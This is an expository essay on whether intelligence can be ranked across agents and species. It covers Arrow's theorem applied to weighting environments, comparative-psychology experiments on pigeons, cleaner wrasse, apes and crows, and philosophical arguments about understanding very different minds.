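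These results don't show that every choice of weights is equally reasonable. The proofs use environments in which a single wrong step can ruin an agent for good. AIXI-like agents do come to act optimally in a large class of environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided it plans ever further ahead. A realist could therefore ignore environments that punish an agent forever for a single step. But the realist would then be using knowledge of the actual world to decide which environments count, and could no longer claim that the measure is universal. This fits fairly well with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that nobody has a privileged way to weight environments.

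### Environments as voters

Another approach is to ignore the size of the scores and compare agents in pairs, counting the environments in which each one wins, so that units make no difference. But with three or more agents, the majority results can form a cycle. Suppose three navigators finish in the order A, B, C in the desert, B, C, A in the forest and C, A, B on the coast. A beats B in two of the three places, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the comparisons produce no ranking.

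In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explains the four conditions that Arrow thought a reasonable rule should meet. Applied to agents and environments, they are:

1. The rule produces a complete ranking of the agents, however the environments rank them.
2. If one agent does better than another in every environment, it ranks higher overall.
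3. The overall order of two agents depends only on how each environment orders those two.
4. No single environment is a "dictator" that always decides which of two agents ranks higher.

If there are at least three agents and a finite number of environments, no rule meets all four conditions.

The third condition, which Arrow called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, is the most controversial, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose we try to avoid arbitrary units by giving the best navigator in each place 1 and the worst 0. If only A and B compete, each wins once and they tie with an average of 0.5. Now a poor navigator, D, enters, with 0 in the desert and 0.2 in the forest. Because B is no longer the worst in the desert, its score there rises from 0 to a third, and it overtakes A by 0.67 to 0.5.

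Alexander uses this theory to compare agents without giving them scores. In his scheme, each environment votes on whether agent A is more intelligent than agent B, less intelligent or equally intelligent, by comparing the rewards they earn there. Letting one environment decide everything would be a bad idea, because for any agent there is another that ignores all its observations, repeats the first agent's actions in that environment and earns the same reward.

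Arrow's theorem leaves only such dictatorships when the number of environments is finite. With infinitely many, other rules exist. They use a mathematical object called a *free ultrafilter*, which we can think of as a list of winning coalitions of environments. An agent wins if the environments that vote for it form a coalition on the list. The list has to obey these rules:

- Having no votes at all is never enough to win.
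- Adding environments to a winning coalition never makes it lose.
- For any coalition, either it or all the remaining environments together can win.
- The environments that any two winning coalitions have in common also form a winning coalition.
- No single environment is a winning coalition.

The fourth rule is surprising for an election, but it prevents circular rankings. If A beats B in one winning coalition of environments and B beats C in another, then A beats C in the environments the two coalitions share, and the fourth rule makes those shared environments a winning coalition too. Alexander's method therefore ranks every pair of agents consistently.

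Nobody can use Alexander's method in practice, because it requires a free ultrafilter, and mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that none can be exhibited. Different ultrafilters can also produce different rankings. Alexander thinks this partly vindicates scholars who say that nobody can define intelligence, and that different electorates may measure different kinds of it. His method therefore shows realists that complete rankings exist, but gives them no reason to prefer any one of them.

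The method also treats versatility strangely. Suppose that every environment in the electorate is a desert or a forest, and that A always does better than B in deserts and B always does better than A in forests. A navigator that recognises its surroundings and uses A's method in deserts and B's in forests does as well as A in every desert and better than A in every forest. But either the deserts or the forests form a winning coalition, and the votes of the others make no difference. If the deserts form it, the versatile navigator only ties with A, although it dominates A. One of Alexander's theorems implies that such a "team" of two agents always ranks level with one of its members.

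The size of a victory doesn't matter either. An agent gets one vote whether it earns 10,000 more than its rival or 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by arguing that the size of a lead means little, because every environment has a copy in which all the rewards are 10,000 times as large.

Alexander cautions that environments don't fully fit Arrow's theorem, which assumes that how a voter votes in one election is independent of how it votes in another. Environments are more constrained. If a desert prefers A to B, it must also prefer any navigator that behaves like A in that desert. Other solutions might therefore exist, although he conjectures that this loophole would be difficult to exploit. There is reason to be cautious about it, because the philosopher Michael Morreau has developed a variant of Arrow's theorem for choices between scientific theories that requires only a sufficiently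 "rich" variety of rankings, rather than every possible set of them.

Voting also requires agents that can take part in the same environments. An agent built for a different kind of environment must first be converted, and a fair conversion should preserve which of two agents does better. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, studied four versions of the agent-environment model that differ only in whether agents can act at random and whether environments can. They found that only five of the 12 conversions between these versions are possible, and that no two versions can be converted into each other.

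The proof relies on mixing two random environments in different proportions, which can make an agent's expected reward rise forever without passing a fixed limit. If rewards are whole numbers and nothing is random, the total reward is also a whole number, so it cannot rise forever below a limit. Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether the result holds when rewards can be fractions. The lack of a conversion does not prove that any two agents would swap ranks, but it is a reason to doubt that details of the model are harmless when comparing very different agents.

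### A common unit

Okasha also applies Arrow's theorem to Kuhn's account of how scientists choose between theories, treating criteria such as accuracy and simplicity as voters that rank the theories. Kuhn's difficulty was that scientists can combine the criteria in many acceptable ways, but if Arrow's conditions apply, there is no acceptable way. Two criticisms of universal intelligence differ in a similar way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say there are too many plausible formulas, while a critic who relies on Arrow would say that every formula breaks a reasonable condition.

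Okasha considers several ways around Arrow's theorem. One is to accept a dictator but let the other voters break ties. A biologist could rank navigators by how often they survive in the desert, and look at the forest only when two survive equally often in the desert. This meets Arrow's other conditions. But a tiny lead in the desert, which could be due to measurement error, would outweigh a huge one in the forest.

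Okasha finds the economist Amartya Sen's way around Arrow's result the most attractive. Arrow's voters only rank the options, which leaves out how strongly each prefers one option to another and how one voter's gains compare with another's. Sen replaced the rankings with numerical scores. Arrow's result then follows only if we add the condition that changing a voter's scores doesn't change the overall ranking as long as that voter's order stays the same. This condition would rule out comparing A's lead over B in the desert (0.6) with B's lead over A in the forest (0.5), but A wins at equal weights because its lead is larger.

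We need to compare scores between environments as well as know how large the leads are within each one. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if the scores measure the size of differences but are not comparable between voters, which here are the environments. We could still double the forest scores and leave the desert scores alone, which was the original problem. To add the scores, we have to know how much improvement in the forest is worth a given improvement in the desert. Ranking navigators by their worst result, which would put B ahead by 0.3 to 0.2, requires knowing that a 0.2 in the forest is worse than a 0.3 in the desert.

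The usual solution therefore assumes that results in different environments are comparable, which pluralists deny. Arrow's theorem makes the inference from "no common measure" to "no ranking" much stronger than the example of the side and the diagonal suggested, though it does not show whether pluralists are right. If results from different environments have no common measure, there is no reasonable way to rank three or more agents in every case. But a pluralist who argues this way has to accept Arrow's conditions, and under the second, A still ranks above C.

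Multiplying the scores instead of adding them sometimes removes the need for a common unit. A gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B gets 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so B leads. Doubling the forest scores doubles both products and leaves the order unchanged. But multiplication requires a meaningful zero in each environment. Suppose that wandering at random would score 0.2 in the desert and 0 in the forest. If we subtract 0.2 from each desert score to account for this, A leads by 0.14 to 0.07. We also have to assume that doubling a score is worth as much in the forest as in the desert, which is another exchange rate.

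Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, describes a continuing debate over whether choosing a scientific theory can be modelled as an election. *Arrow's theorem and theory choice* (2014) agrees with Okasha that the impossibility comes from a problem with information, but argues that he has put the problem in the wrong place.

Realists may need only a rough exchange rate between environments. If everyone agrees that the desert deserves between 60% and 80% of the weight, they can rank A above B, because A leads at every weight in that range. If they agree only that it deserves between 30% and 60%, A and B stay unranked, but other pairs may still be ranked. This method ranks one agent above another only when it leads under every reasonable set of weights, and it gives a partial order that can include more pairs than dominance does.

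For a single species, a biologist could estimate reasonable weights by recording where the animals spend their time. But if A belongs to a desert species and B to a forest species, the weights estimated for each species would rank its own navigator first.

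## Ranking animal species

If the same species did best at almost everything, a biologist could weight performance in deserts, forests and puzzle boxes in any proportion and get nearly the same ranking. For much of the twentieth century, comparative psychologists, who study learning and behaviour across species, assumed something like this consistency across tasks. Their experiments since then are the best evidence on whether the assumption is true.

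### The ladder of nature

The idea of ranking living things in a single order is much older than psychology. Aristotle's writings on animals inspired the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, on which plants stand below animals, simple animals below complicated ones, and people above them all. George Romanes, one of the founders of comparative psychology, applied the ladder to minds in the 1880s. He thought that the lower an animal stood, the more it relied on reflexes and the less it could adjust to changed conditions.

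In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that comparative psychology had no theory because it ranked species on a ladder. Researchers compared species such as goldfish, pigeons, rats, cats and monkeys and treated the results as stages in the evolution of intelligence. But these species belong to separate branches of evolution. Monkeys are not descended from cats, or cats from rats, and the goldfish's ancestors have been evolving for just as long as ours since the two lines split. Putting living species in order therefore doesn't show how intelligence evolved. To reconstruct that history, researchers have to start from the family tree and work out what the common ancestors were like.

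Hodos and Campbell's criticism does not rule out ranking species by performance, since such a ranking does not depend on ancestry. It only means that researchers have to test the animals, because they cannot infer the order from the family tree.

The idea of a ladder also still influences which tests researchers choose. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Robert Barton and Louise Barrett note that psychologists routinely speak of "higher" or "advanced" cognition, while biologists seldom speak of higher locomotion or sophisticated metabolism. Some researchers have called crows "feathered apes", which treats primates as the standard of comparison. If the "advanced" abilities are the ones that people recognise in themselves, tests of those abilities will probably rank the animals most like people near the top.

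### Macphail's null hypothesis

The British psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed the experiments on vertebrates and concluded in the 1980s that there were no differences in intelligence, "either qualitative or quantitative", among non-human vertebrates. He called a difference qualitative if one species has a mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently.

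Many species had failed tests that others passed. Macphail responded that *contextual variables* might explain these failures, an idea that M. E. Bitterman had put forward in 1965. These are differences in perception, movement or motivation that can cause a failure without any difference in intelligence. Bitterman was discussing fish that had done badly at *reversal learning*, in which an animal learns which of two options brings food and the researcher then swaps them. The fish may have been less able than rats, or they may have been less hungry or found it harder to see the options.

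Pigeons are the best-documented case. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) reviews experiments in which an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and must choose the option that matches it. An animal that has learned the general rule should also succeed with colours or shapes it has never seen. Chimpanzees and monkeys did, but pigeons mostly did not in early experiments.

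The trouble was that pigeons tend to memorise the whole display. With two training shapes there are only four displays, because either shape can be the sample and the match can be on the left or the right. With three shapes there are twelve, because each sample can also appear with either of two wrong options. In a later experiment, researchers trained pigeons with three shapes and made them peck the sample 20 times before the options appeared. These pigeons applied the rule to a new colour and a new shape just as well as monkeys did. When both new items were shapes, the pigeons and the monkeys failed.

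Contextual variables are a convincing explanation here because the failure disappeared when somebody changed them. The explanation is much weaker when nobody has shown this. Bitterman and Macphail both saw that there is no complete list of such variables, so a defender of the null hypothesis can always suggest that a species that failed 20 versions of a test might pass another.

Macphail's peers mostly received his claim badly, and one called it the epitaph on the headstone of their field. Colombo and Scarf think half of it has held up well. They find no mechanism that one non-human vertebrate has and another definitely lacks, though their review covers only apes, monkeys, rats and birds. But they think species differ quantitatively, because monkeys often succeed under conditions where pigeons need special arrangements. They propose that the main difference in intelligence between animals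 is how much a researcher has to allow for contextual variables.

The evidence that different species use the same mechanisms is weaker than the evidence that they reach the same results. Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to touch five items in a fixed order, A to E. When researchers then show them only two of the items, monkeys take longer to respond to the second if items between the two are missing, as if they were running through the list in their heads. Pigeons show no such delay. Later experiments established that pigeons, like monkeys, know the order of the middle items, but this does not explain why only the monkeys slow down.

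### Gibbons and strings

An animal's result on an intelligence test can depend on the shape of its hands. In a common test of problem-solving, the animal has to pull a string to get food that is out of reach. Gibbons had done poorly when the strings lay flat on the ground, which made them seem less intelligent than other apes. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings off the surface, and the gibbons pulled them in without difficulty. Their long, hook-like fingers and a thumb set far down the hand are excellent for swinging from branches but awkward for picking up a string from a flat surface.

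The original test had therefore required the animal both to understand that pulling the string would bring the food and to get hold of the string. Raising the string made it easy for a gibbon to get hold of, but the gibbon still had to understand what pulling it would do.

Motivation can have the same effect as anatomy. In several experiments, chimpanzees had to beg people for food, and they showed little awareness of what the people could see. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these results with experiments in which two chimpanzees competed for food. Those chimpanzees took account of what their rival could see, and even of what it had seen earlier.

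### The fish that beat the apes

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites and mucus off larger fish, known as clients. Some clients live nearby and will wait their turn, while others are passing through and leave if they aren't served at once. A cleaner therefore eats more if it serves the visitors first. In *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, Salwiczek, Prétôt and colleagues (2012) recreated this choice in the laboratory with two plates of identical food. If the animal ate from the "permanent" plate first, the researcher took the other one away. If it ate from the "ephemeral" plate first, it could eat from both. Since the food was the same, the animal had to learn which plate to choose first from whether the other one was taken away.

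Each animal had up to 100 trials. The researchers then swapped the roles of the plates for animals that had learned the task.

| | Number tested | Learned within 100 trials | Learned after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult cleaner wrasse | 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Juvenile cleaner wrasse | 7 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys | 8 | 0 | 7 of 8 |
| Chimpanzees | 4 | 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Orang-utans | 4 | 0 | 1 of 3 |

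The capuchins and orang-utans in the last column learned the original task only after the researchers changed the procedure, for instance by shortening the wait between trials. The capuchins then coped with the swap about as well as the fish did.

This result contradicts the idea of a ladder of nature, but it is not good evidence that cleaner wrasse are cleverer than apes, and Salwiczek and colleagues do not claim that it is. They suggest that the fish either were applying a rule they already used on the reef or treated the plates as clients and disliked losing one. Juveniles meet visiting clients about a third as often as adults do, which may be why most of them failed. The researchers also tested two fish of a related species that follows its clients around and so seldom has to choose between them. One failed to learn in 200 trials, and the other learned in 70 but could not adapt to the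 swap. This fits the explanation, though two fish are a very small sample.

The primates also had disadvantages unrelated to the problem. They had all grown up in captivity with several meals a day, whereas the fish came from the wild. The apes found the test so frustrating that they walked out when they had to wait five minutes between trials. In later sessions they often hit the trays or refused to take part.

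Prétôt, Bshary and Brosnan (2016), in *Factors influencing the different performance of fish and primates*, point out that one species may have to discover which cue matters before it can work on the problem, while another attends to that cue from the start. In the original test the cue was the colour and pattern of the plate, but a monkey may well pay more attention to the food. Other versions moved the task to a computer, which removed the distraction of a human experimenter, and adapted it to the way monkeys find food. The monkeys then performed as well overall as the fish had in the original test.

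The same experiments cause a problem for Colombo and Scarf's proposal. If intelligence means needing few special arrangements, monkeys beat pigeons at matching, but cleaner wrasse beat monkeys at choosing plates. Researchers designed the first version of the plate test around the wrasse, so the fish needed no special arrangements. The number a species needs therefore depends partly on which species the test was designed for.

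Cleaner wrasse also do poorly on some tests. *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages* (2025) reports that the fish did not get past the first stages of working memory tests, although the tests imitated the way a cleaner inspects different parts of a client. In *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task*, Gingins and colleagues (2018) found that the fish's skill at reversal learning varied with the experimental set-up.

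### Self-control and the size of the brain

Comparing two species like this cannot reveal a pattern across the animal kingdom. In 2014 Evan MacLean and many colleagues looked for one by giving the same two tests of self-control to 567 animals of 36 species.

In the *cylinder task*, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal had to go to the open end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall. In the *A-not-B task*, the animal found food several times in one place and then watched the researcher move it to another. The animal failed if it kept searching the old place.

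The species with the largest brains did best, and absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than any other measure. The size of a species' social groups was a poor predictor. These results seemed to support the realists' view, because they linked performance across many species to a quantity that anyone can measure.

*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (2016) reports that three species of the crow family did as well as great apes at the cylinder task, although a jackdaw's brain weighs about 5 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (2018) reports a similar result for a songbird. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* (2018) found that cats also matched the apes, and attributes the differences in performance to the size of the apparatus rather than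 the brain. Brain volume may still predict scores fairly well among primates, who made up much of the original sample, but it is a poor predictor of how a primate compares with a bird.

It is also unclear how much either task has to do with self-control. Psychologists usually use the word to mean turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, but the cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a useless movement. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* (2017) points out that parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a better reward but did badly on the cylinder task. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) argues for similar reasons that MacLean and colleagues' conclusion provides no insight into how self-control evolved.

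An animal can fail the A-not-B task because it did not follow the experimenter's hand, and in 2016 Sarah Jelbert and colleagues reported that training in hand-tracking improved the scores of New Caledonian crows. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalyses MacLean and colleagues' data, finds that only monkeys and apes did better at this task than random choice among the three cups, and concludes that self-control is unique to them. This conclusion is too strong, because the comparison included only three species of birds and one of rodents. The reanalysis also states that brain size was related to the scores only in monkeys and apes, but the figure it cites for other mammals comes from the A-not-B task alone. On the cylinder task, MacLean and colleagues found the relation in non-primates too.

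Even researchers who accept brain size as a yardstick have to decide how to measure it. An elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as a person's, which is why many have preferred to allow for the size of the body. The best-known way of doing so is the *encephalisation quotient*, which divides the weight of the brain by the weight expected for a mammal of that size:

EQ = *brain* / (0.12 × *body*^(2/3))

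with both weights in grams. For a 3-kilogram capuchin with a brain of 70 grams, the expected weight is about 25 grams and the quotient is 2.8. For a 120-kilogram gorilla with a brain of 480 grams, the expected weight is about 292 grams and the quotient is 1.6. The gorilla leads by almost seven to one on brain weight, but the capuchin leads on the quotient. In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues found that overall brain size predicted the cognitive performance of non-human primates better than the quotient did. This was a reason to prefer it for primates, but they could only find it out by testing the animals first. Brain size therefore cannot replace the tests as a way of ranking species.

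### A general factor in animals

Other researchers give several tests to many members of one species and look for a general factor like Spearman's. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) reviews experiments in which mice took five tests of different kinds of learning. Mice that did well in one tended to do well in the others, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variation. Most bird species tested so far gave similar results, but song sparrows did not. Across animal studies, the share ranges from 30 to 60%, according to *General cognitive performance declines with female age* (2022), compared with about 40% in people.

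These percentages sound more impressive than they are. If *n* tests all correlate with one another to the same degree *r*, the first component accounts for a share of

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

of the variation. With five unrelated tests the share is already 20%. A share of 38 to 43% therefore requires an average correlation of only about 0.23 to 0.29. In a battery of ten tests, a share of 40% would require a correlation of 0.33, so equal percentages from batteries of different lengths do not mean equally strong general factors. Chance also inflates the figure when a sample is small, and many studies of animals have tested fewer than 20.

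Looking directly at the correlations between test scores is safer. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 of them and found an average of about 0.19, which means that animals' scores on one test account for less than 4% of the variation in their scores on another. They warn that the usual methods, which reduce many scores to a few factors, can produce spurious results if researchers apply them incorrectly. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* (2019) raises a similar concern and lists three studies that looked for a general factor, in which 26 of the 45 correlations between tasks were below 0.25.

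A weak positive correlation between scores on different tests is still a correlation, and noise in the tests can make it look weaker than it is. An animal's score can depend, for example, on how hungry or nervous it was that day. But such influences can also create a correlation, if a bold animal scores higher on several tests because it approaches every new apparatus sooner than a timid one.

In 2017 Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They concluded that the results were consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but wanted further tests of whether the statistical factor reflected it. David Shuker and four colleagues, Barton and Barrett among them, replied that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a trait that could evolve. The factor can also appear because the tests are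 too alike. If five puzzles all depend on associating a cue with food, an animal that forms associations well will do well on all of them, because they all measure the same ability.

Even a strong general factor within every species would not be enough to rank the species against each other. For example, three animals of one species might score 2, 3 and 4 on a test of spatial memory and 7, 8 and 9 on a test of handling objects, while three animals of another species score 7, 8 and 9 on spatial memory and 2, 3 and 4 on handling. The two scores correlate perfectly within each species, but the first species is better at handling objects and the second has better spatial memory, so their ranking depends entirely on how much weight each test is given.

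To rank species, we need to know whether those that are good at one thing are also good at others. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland examined this in 2011 by counting published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food in 62 primate species. After adjusting for how much researchers had studied each species and for other factors, they found that the five counts were correlated, and that a combined measure was related to brain volume and to learning in captivity. This is the best evidence that a ranking of related species need not depend much on how much weight each ability is given. Its main weakness is that observers probably notice and publish clever behaviour more readily in species they already think are clever.

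### Specialists

Bräuer and colleagues think psychologists have been too quick to assume that skills come in clusters. In their view, an animal's abilities are adaptations to particular demands, and abilities such as using tools, following a pointing finger and cooperating can evolve independently of one another.

Bräuer and colleagues' clearest example of a species with uneven abilities is the dog. Dogs are outstanding at using human gestures, but they are worse than wolves at finding hidden food from physical clues, and they cooperate poorly with other dogs. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools in the wild, but other members of the crow family do just as well at dropping stones into a tube of water to raise floating food, and ravens and keas, a kind of parrot, solve most string-pulling problems more fully. Chimpanzees live in complicated societies and do well in many tests of social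 understanding, but orang-utans, which live mostly alone, are better at holding back an impulse. Bräuer and colleagues suggest this is because a chimpanzee that waits is likely to lose its food to a companion.

People are not always at the top either. Some birds that store food remember more than 100 hiding places for months. Pigeons have also outdone people at the Monty Hall problem, in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. After the player chooses a door, the host opens another that has no prize behind it and offers the player the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three. Pigeons learned to switch on nearly every trial, while people tended to switch only about as often as switching paid off. A person who switches at random on two-thirds of trials wins

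(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/9

of the time, or about 56%, compared with 67% for a player who always switches. People may do this because they are looking for a pattern that would let them win every time, a habit that is useful when there is a pattern to find.

These cases refute the claim that a species that is good at one thing is good at everything. They are weaker evidence against the claim that skills *tend* to go together, because Bräuer and colleagues deliberately picked examples that contradict it. A tall person can have small feet, although height and foot size are correlated. The evidence on the crows is also thin, as Bräuer and colleagues acknowledge, because the birds were tested in captivity with artificial equipment. They doubt only that abilities always form the same clusters in other species as in people, and do not deny that such clusters exist.

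### Can anyone separate a mind from its body?

Macphail and many of his critics agreed that a researcher could in principle allow for differences in species' senses and limbs and then compare their intelligence. In 2024 Zegni Triki and colleagues proposed a new version of Macphail's view, in which fish, reptiles, birds and mammals may have similar amounts of cognition and differ in brain size mainly because of differences in their senses and movements.

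Barton and Barrett think the whole approach is mistaken. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Animals with different bodies explore the world and learn about it in different ways.
2. Brains have no separate part that does the thinking while the rest handles the senses and movement.
3. If a researcher removes the effects of the senses and movement, there is therefore no pure cognition left over.
4. So psychologists have no species-neutral intelligence to compare.

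They support the second premise by pointing out that visual processing spreads through most of a primate's brain. A macaque's first visual area is about half the size of a human's, but its later visual areas are only 14% of the human size. These later areas are also involved in attention, working memory and handling numbers, so it is hard to classify them as visual or cognitive.

Experiments also suggest that bodies affect performance on tests that seem to measure only thought. Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues showed three species of monkeys a conjuring trick in which one hand seems to take food from the other but does not. Monkeys with opposable thumbs tended to fall for it, while marmosets, which lack them, mostly did not. Similarly, a human baby that fails the A-not-B task, one of the two that MacLean and colleagues used, may pass if somebody attaches weights to its arms or stands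 it up. Neither change should matter if the task measures only whether the baby has a stable idea of a hidden object.

A defender of the traditional approach can accept all of this and still reject the conclusion. Macphail could have called the weights on the baby's arms a contextual variable. Beck made the gibbon's hand matter less by raising the strings, without having to find a border between thinking and moving in its brain. The later versions of the plate test did something similar for monkeys. Researchers can therefore often find out how much the body contributes to a score by changing what it has to do, even if the brain handles thinking and moving together.

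Barton and Barrett reasonably reply that nobody knows when to stop adjusting a test to suit each species. A string at the right height puts gibbons and chimpanzees on roughly equal terms because both have hands and shoulders. No height is obviously as convenient for an octopus, whose arms have no joints and taste what they touch. This uncertainty made Macphail's hypothesis hard to refute, and it also makes it hard to confirm that any test of such different animals is fair.

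Still, their argument is more about what lies behind behaviour than about behaviour itself. They accept that very different animals can behave intelligently and that they share some problems, such as putting movements in the right order to get a reward. They compare brain size to engine size, which tells us little about how an engine works, and add that we can at least compare the speed of vehicles directly, but not the intelligence of animals. But we can also directly compare how many trials animals take to learn which plate to choose. If their argument is right, psychologists have to stop treating that number as a sample of a hidden quantity, but they can still compare it.

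### Tasks, relatives and all animals

Comparisons of species on a single task are the best supported, provided they state the test conditions. For example, adult cleaner wrasse learned the original plate test faster than capuchins did, and anyone can try to repeat that result. The later experiments undermine the broader claim that cleaner wrasse are better than capuchins at planning ahead. Researchers could make comparisons between species more informative by testing each species on many versions of a task and reporting how its scores change, instead of looking for one fair version.

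Comparisons between related species can support stronger conclusions, because relatives share most of their anatomy and senses. If wolves are better than dogs at using physical clues to find food, the shape of their paws is unlikely to be the reason. Differences between relatives are also more useful for studying evolution, since the species separated fairly recently and biologists can look for what changed in their way of life. Among primates there is reasonable evidence for an overall ranking that does not depend much on the choice of tests. Some primates probably still cannot be ranked against each other, because orang-utans can do better than chimpanzees at one task and worse at another.

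The data do not support a ranking of all animals. MacLean and colleagues' 36 species were mostly mammals, and the measure that best predicted their scores failed to predict scores when researchers tested more birds. No one has given fish, birds, mammals and octopuses the same broad set of tests, and the low correlations between tests within species give no reason to expect that a few tests could replace the rest. Some pairs can still be ranked. A sponge has no nervous system and would score below a crow on every test described here, so it would rank lower however the tests were weighted. Crows and octopuses cannot yet be ranked because researchers do not have a set of tests that suits both bodies.

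## Understanding between agents with different bodies

Nobody needs to know what an octopus makes of a puzzle box to record whether it gets the food. An animal can do well on a test and remain a mystery to the people who gave it. Pluralists think that very different agents will probably stay mysteries to one another. Oldenburg and colleagues word the claim as a failure to understand the other's intelligence "as a whole", but they do not define understanding, which could mean any of these:

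- *Predicting* an agent is being able to tell what it will do next.
- *Explaining its strategy* is knowing how it turns perceptions and memory into action.
- *Sharing its concepts* is sorting things into the same kinds as it does, or being able to learn to.
- *Knowing its experience* is knowing how the world seems to it, if it seems any way at all.

Understanding another agent can mean predicting its behaviour, explaining that behaviour, sharing concepts with it, or knowing what its experience is like. People often manage one of these without another. A dog owner may predict that the dog will bark at the postman without being able to explain why. Biologists can largely explain how a desert ant gets home, but they don't know whether being an ant feels like anything. A doctor who has never had a migraine can share the concept of migraine with a patient who has one every week.

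Understanding can also go in only one direction. Ants don't understand biologists, and that alone means that ants and people don't understand *each other*. The interesting question is whether people, or any other agents that try to understand very different ones, are bound to fail.

### Lions, bats and alien scientists

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." Just before this, he describes travellers who have mastered the language of a country with strange traditions but still cannot understand its people. Wittgenstein thought that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities. If so, a dictionary of a lion's language would not help someone who does not share in the lion's life.

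The remark concerns concepts and reasons for acting. It doesn't rule out prediction, since people who work with lions can often tell when one is about to charge. It is also a single sentence with little argument behind it. The comparison with travellers suggests that the difficulty is a matter of degree, because travellers who stay for years usually come to understand more. Lions, like people, also get hungry, sleep, feel pain and look after their young, so if a lion said it was hungry, people would probably understand much of what it meant.

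Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) argues that people cannot know what a bat's experience is like. Most bats find their way by calling and listening for the echoes. A person can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down all day and catching insects in the mouth, but Nagel points out that this only shows what it would be like for a *person* to behave like a bat. We imagine new experiences by recombining our own, and none of ours seems much like sonar. Nagel applies the same reasoning to other people, arguing that those who see and hear cannot know the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth.

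None of this prevents biologists from explaining how a bat hunts. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second and has to go out and back, so an object at a distance of *d* metres returns an echo after

*t* = 2*d* / 343

seconds. An echo that takes 6 thousandths of a second comes from about 1 metre away. Nagel accepts that people can describe bat sonar as a kind of three-dimensional forward perception. In a footnote he adds that some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking or tapping a cane, and that knowing what this is like might help a person imagine the bat's experience. Pluralists therefore cannot use Nagel to show that a bat's intelligence is beyond us, unless they also show that the feel of sonar is part of its intelligence.

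The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1980s that aliens might have a science quite unlike ours, even though they live in the same universe. He thought science depends both on the world and on the particular senses, needs and interests of those who study it. Jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea, where nothing keeps its shape, might have little use for our geometry and might compare amounts without ever counting. The inhabitants of a planet without lodestones or lightning might never have a reason to study electromagnetism.

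Rescher's examples make it plausible that aliens would start with different concepts, but they don't show that humans and aliens couldn't learn each other's. Physicists, for example, work with neutrinos and magnetic fields, which humans can't sense. Rescher also counts the aliens as having a science only because they use it to explain, predict and control what happens around them, so people could compare its predictions with their own, just as astronomers can compare Ptolemy's predictions with Copernicus's.

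### Two arguments that minds must overlap

Donald Davidson thought the idea of a completely alien set of concepts did not make sense. His argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) is roughly this:

1. Creatures with a conceptual scheme have a language that expresses it.
2. We can recognise behaviour as language only by interpreting some of it.
3. To interpret speakers, we have to assume that they agree with us about most ordinary things.
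4. If we could not interpret any of a creature's behaviour, we would therefore have no ground to call it language.
5. So we could never have a ground to credit a creature with a scheme that we could not interpret at all.

The third premise is more reasonable than it sounds. Suppose a stranger says the same word whenever it starts to rain. We would guess the word has to do with rain, but only because we assume the stranger can tell when it is raining. If the stranger were usually wrong about the weather, we couldn't infer the word's meaning from when they said it.

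Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson was inferring what can exist from what we can recognise. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and one of them might use Davidson's argument to conclude that there was nothing there to understand. This seems a good objection to any claim about which minds exist. It is weaker against the conclusion above, which is only about when we have grounds to credit a creature with concepts.

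Davidson's argument also does not address much of what pluralists claim. They say that we may fail to understand another intelligence as a whole, even if we understand parts of it. His first premise also does not fit an octopus, which has no known language. We credit it with some grasp of its surroundings because it gets the box through the hole, which we can see without translating anything.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argues in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people and aliens would think in similar ways, and so could converse if the aliens were willing. His reason does not depend on language. All problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, and in his view they need ways of representing objects, causes and goals to cope with these limits.

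Minsky's clearest example is memory. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a quadrillion. An animal that remembered only whole scenes would practically never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. It has to pick out parts that stay the same from one scene to the next, which he calls objects.

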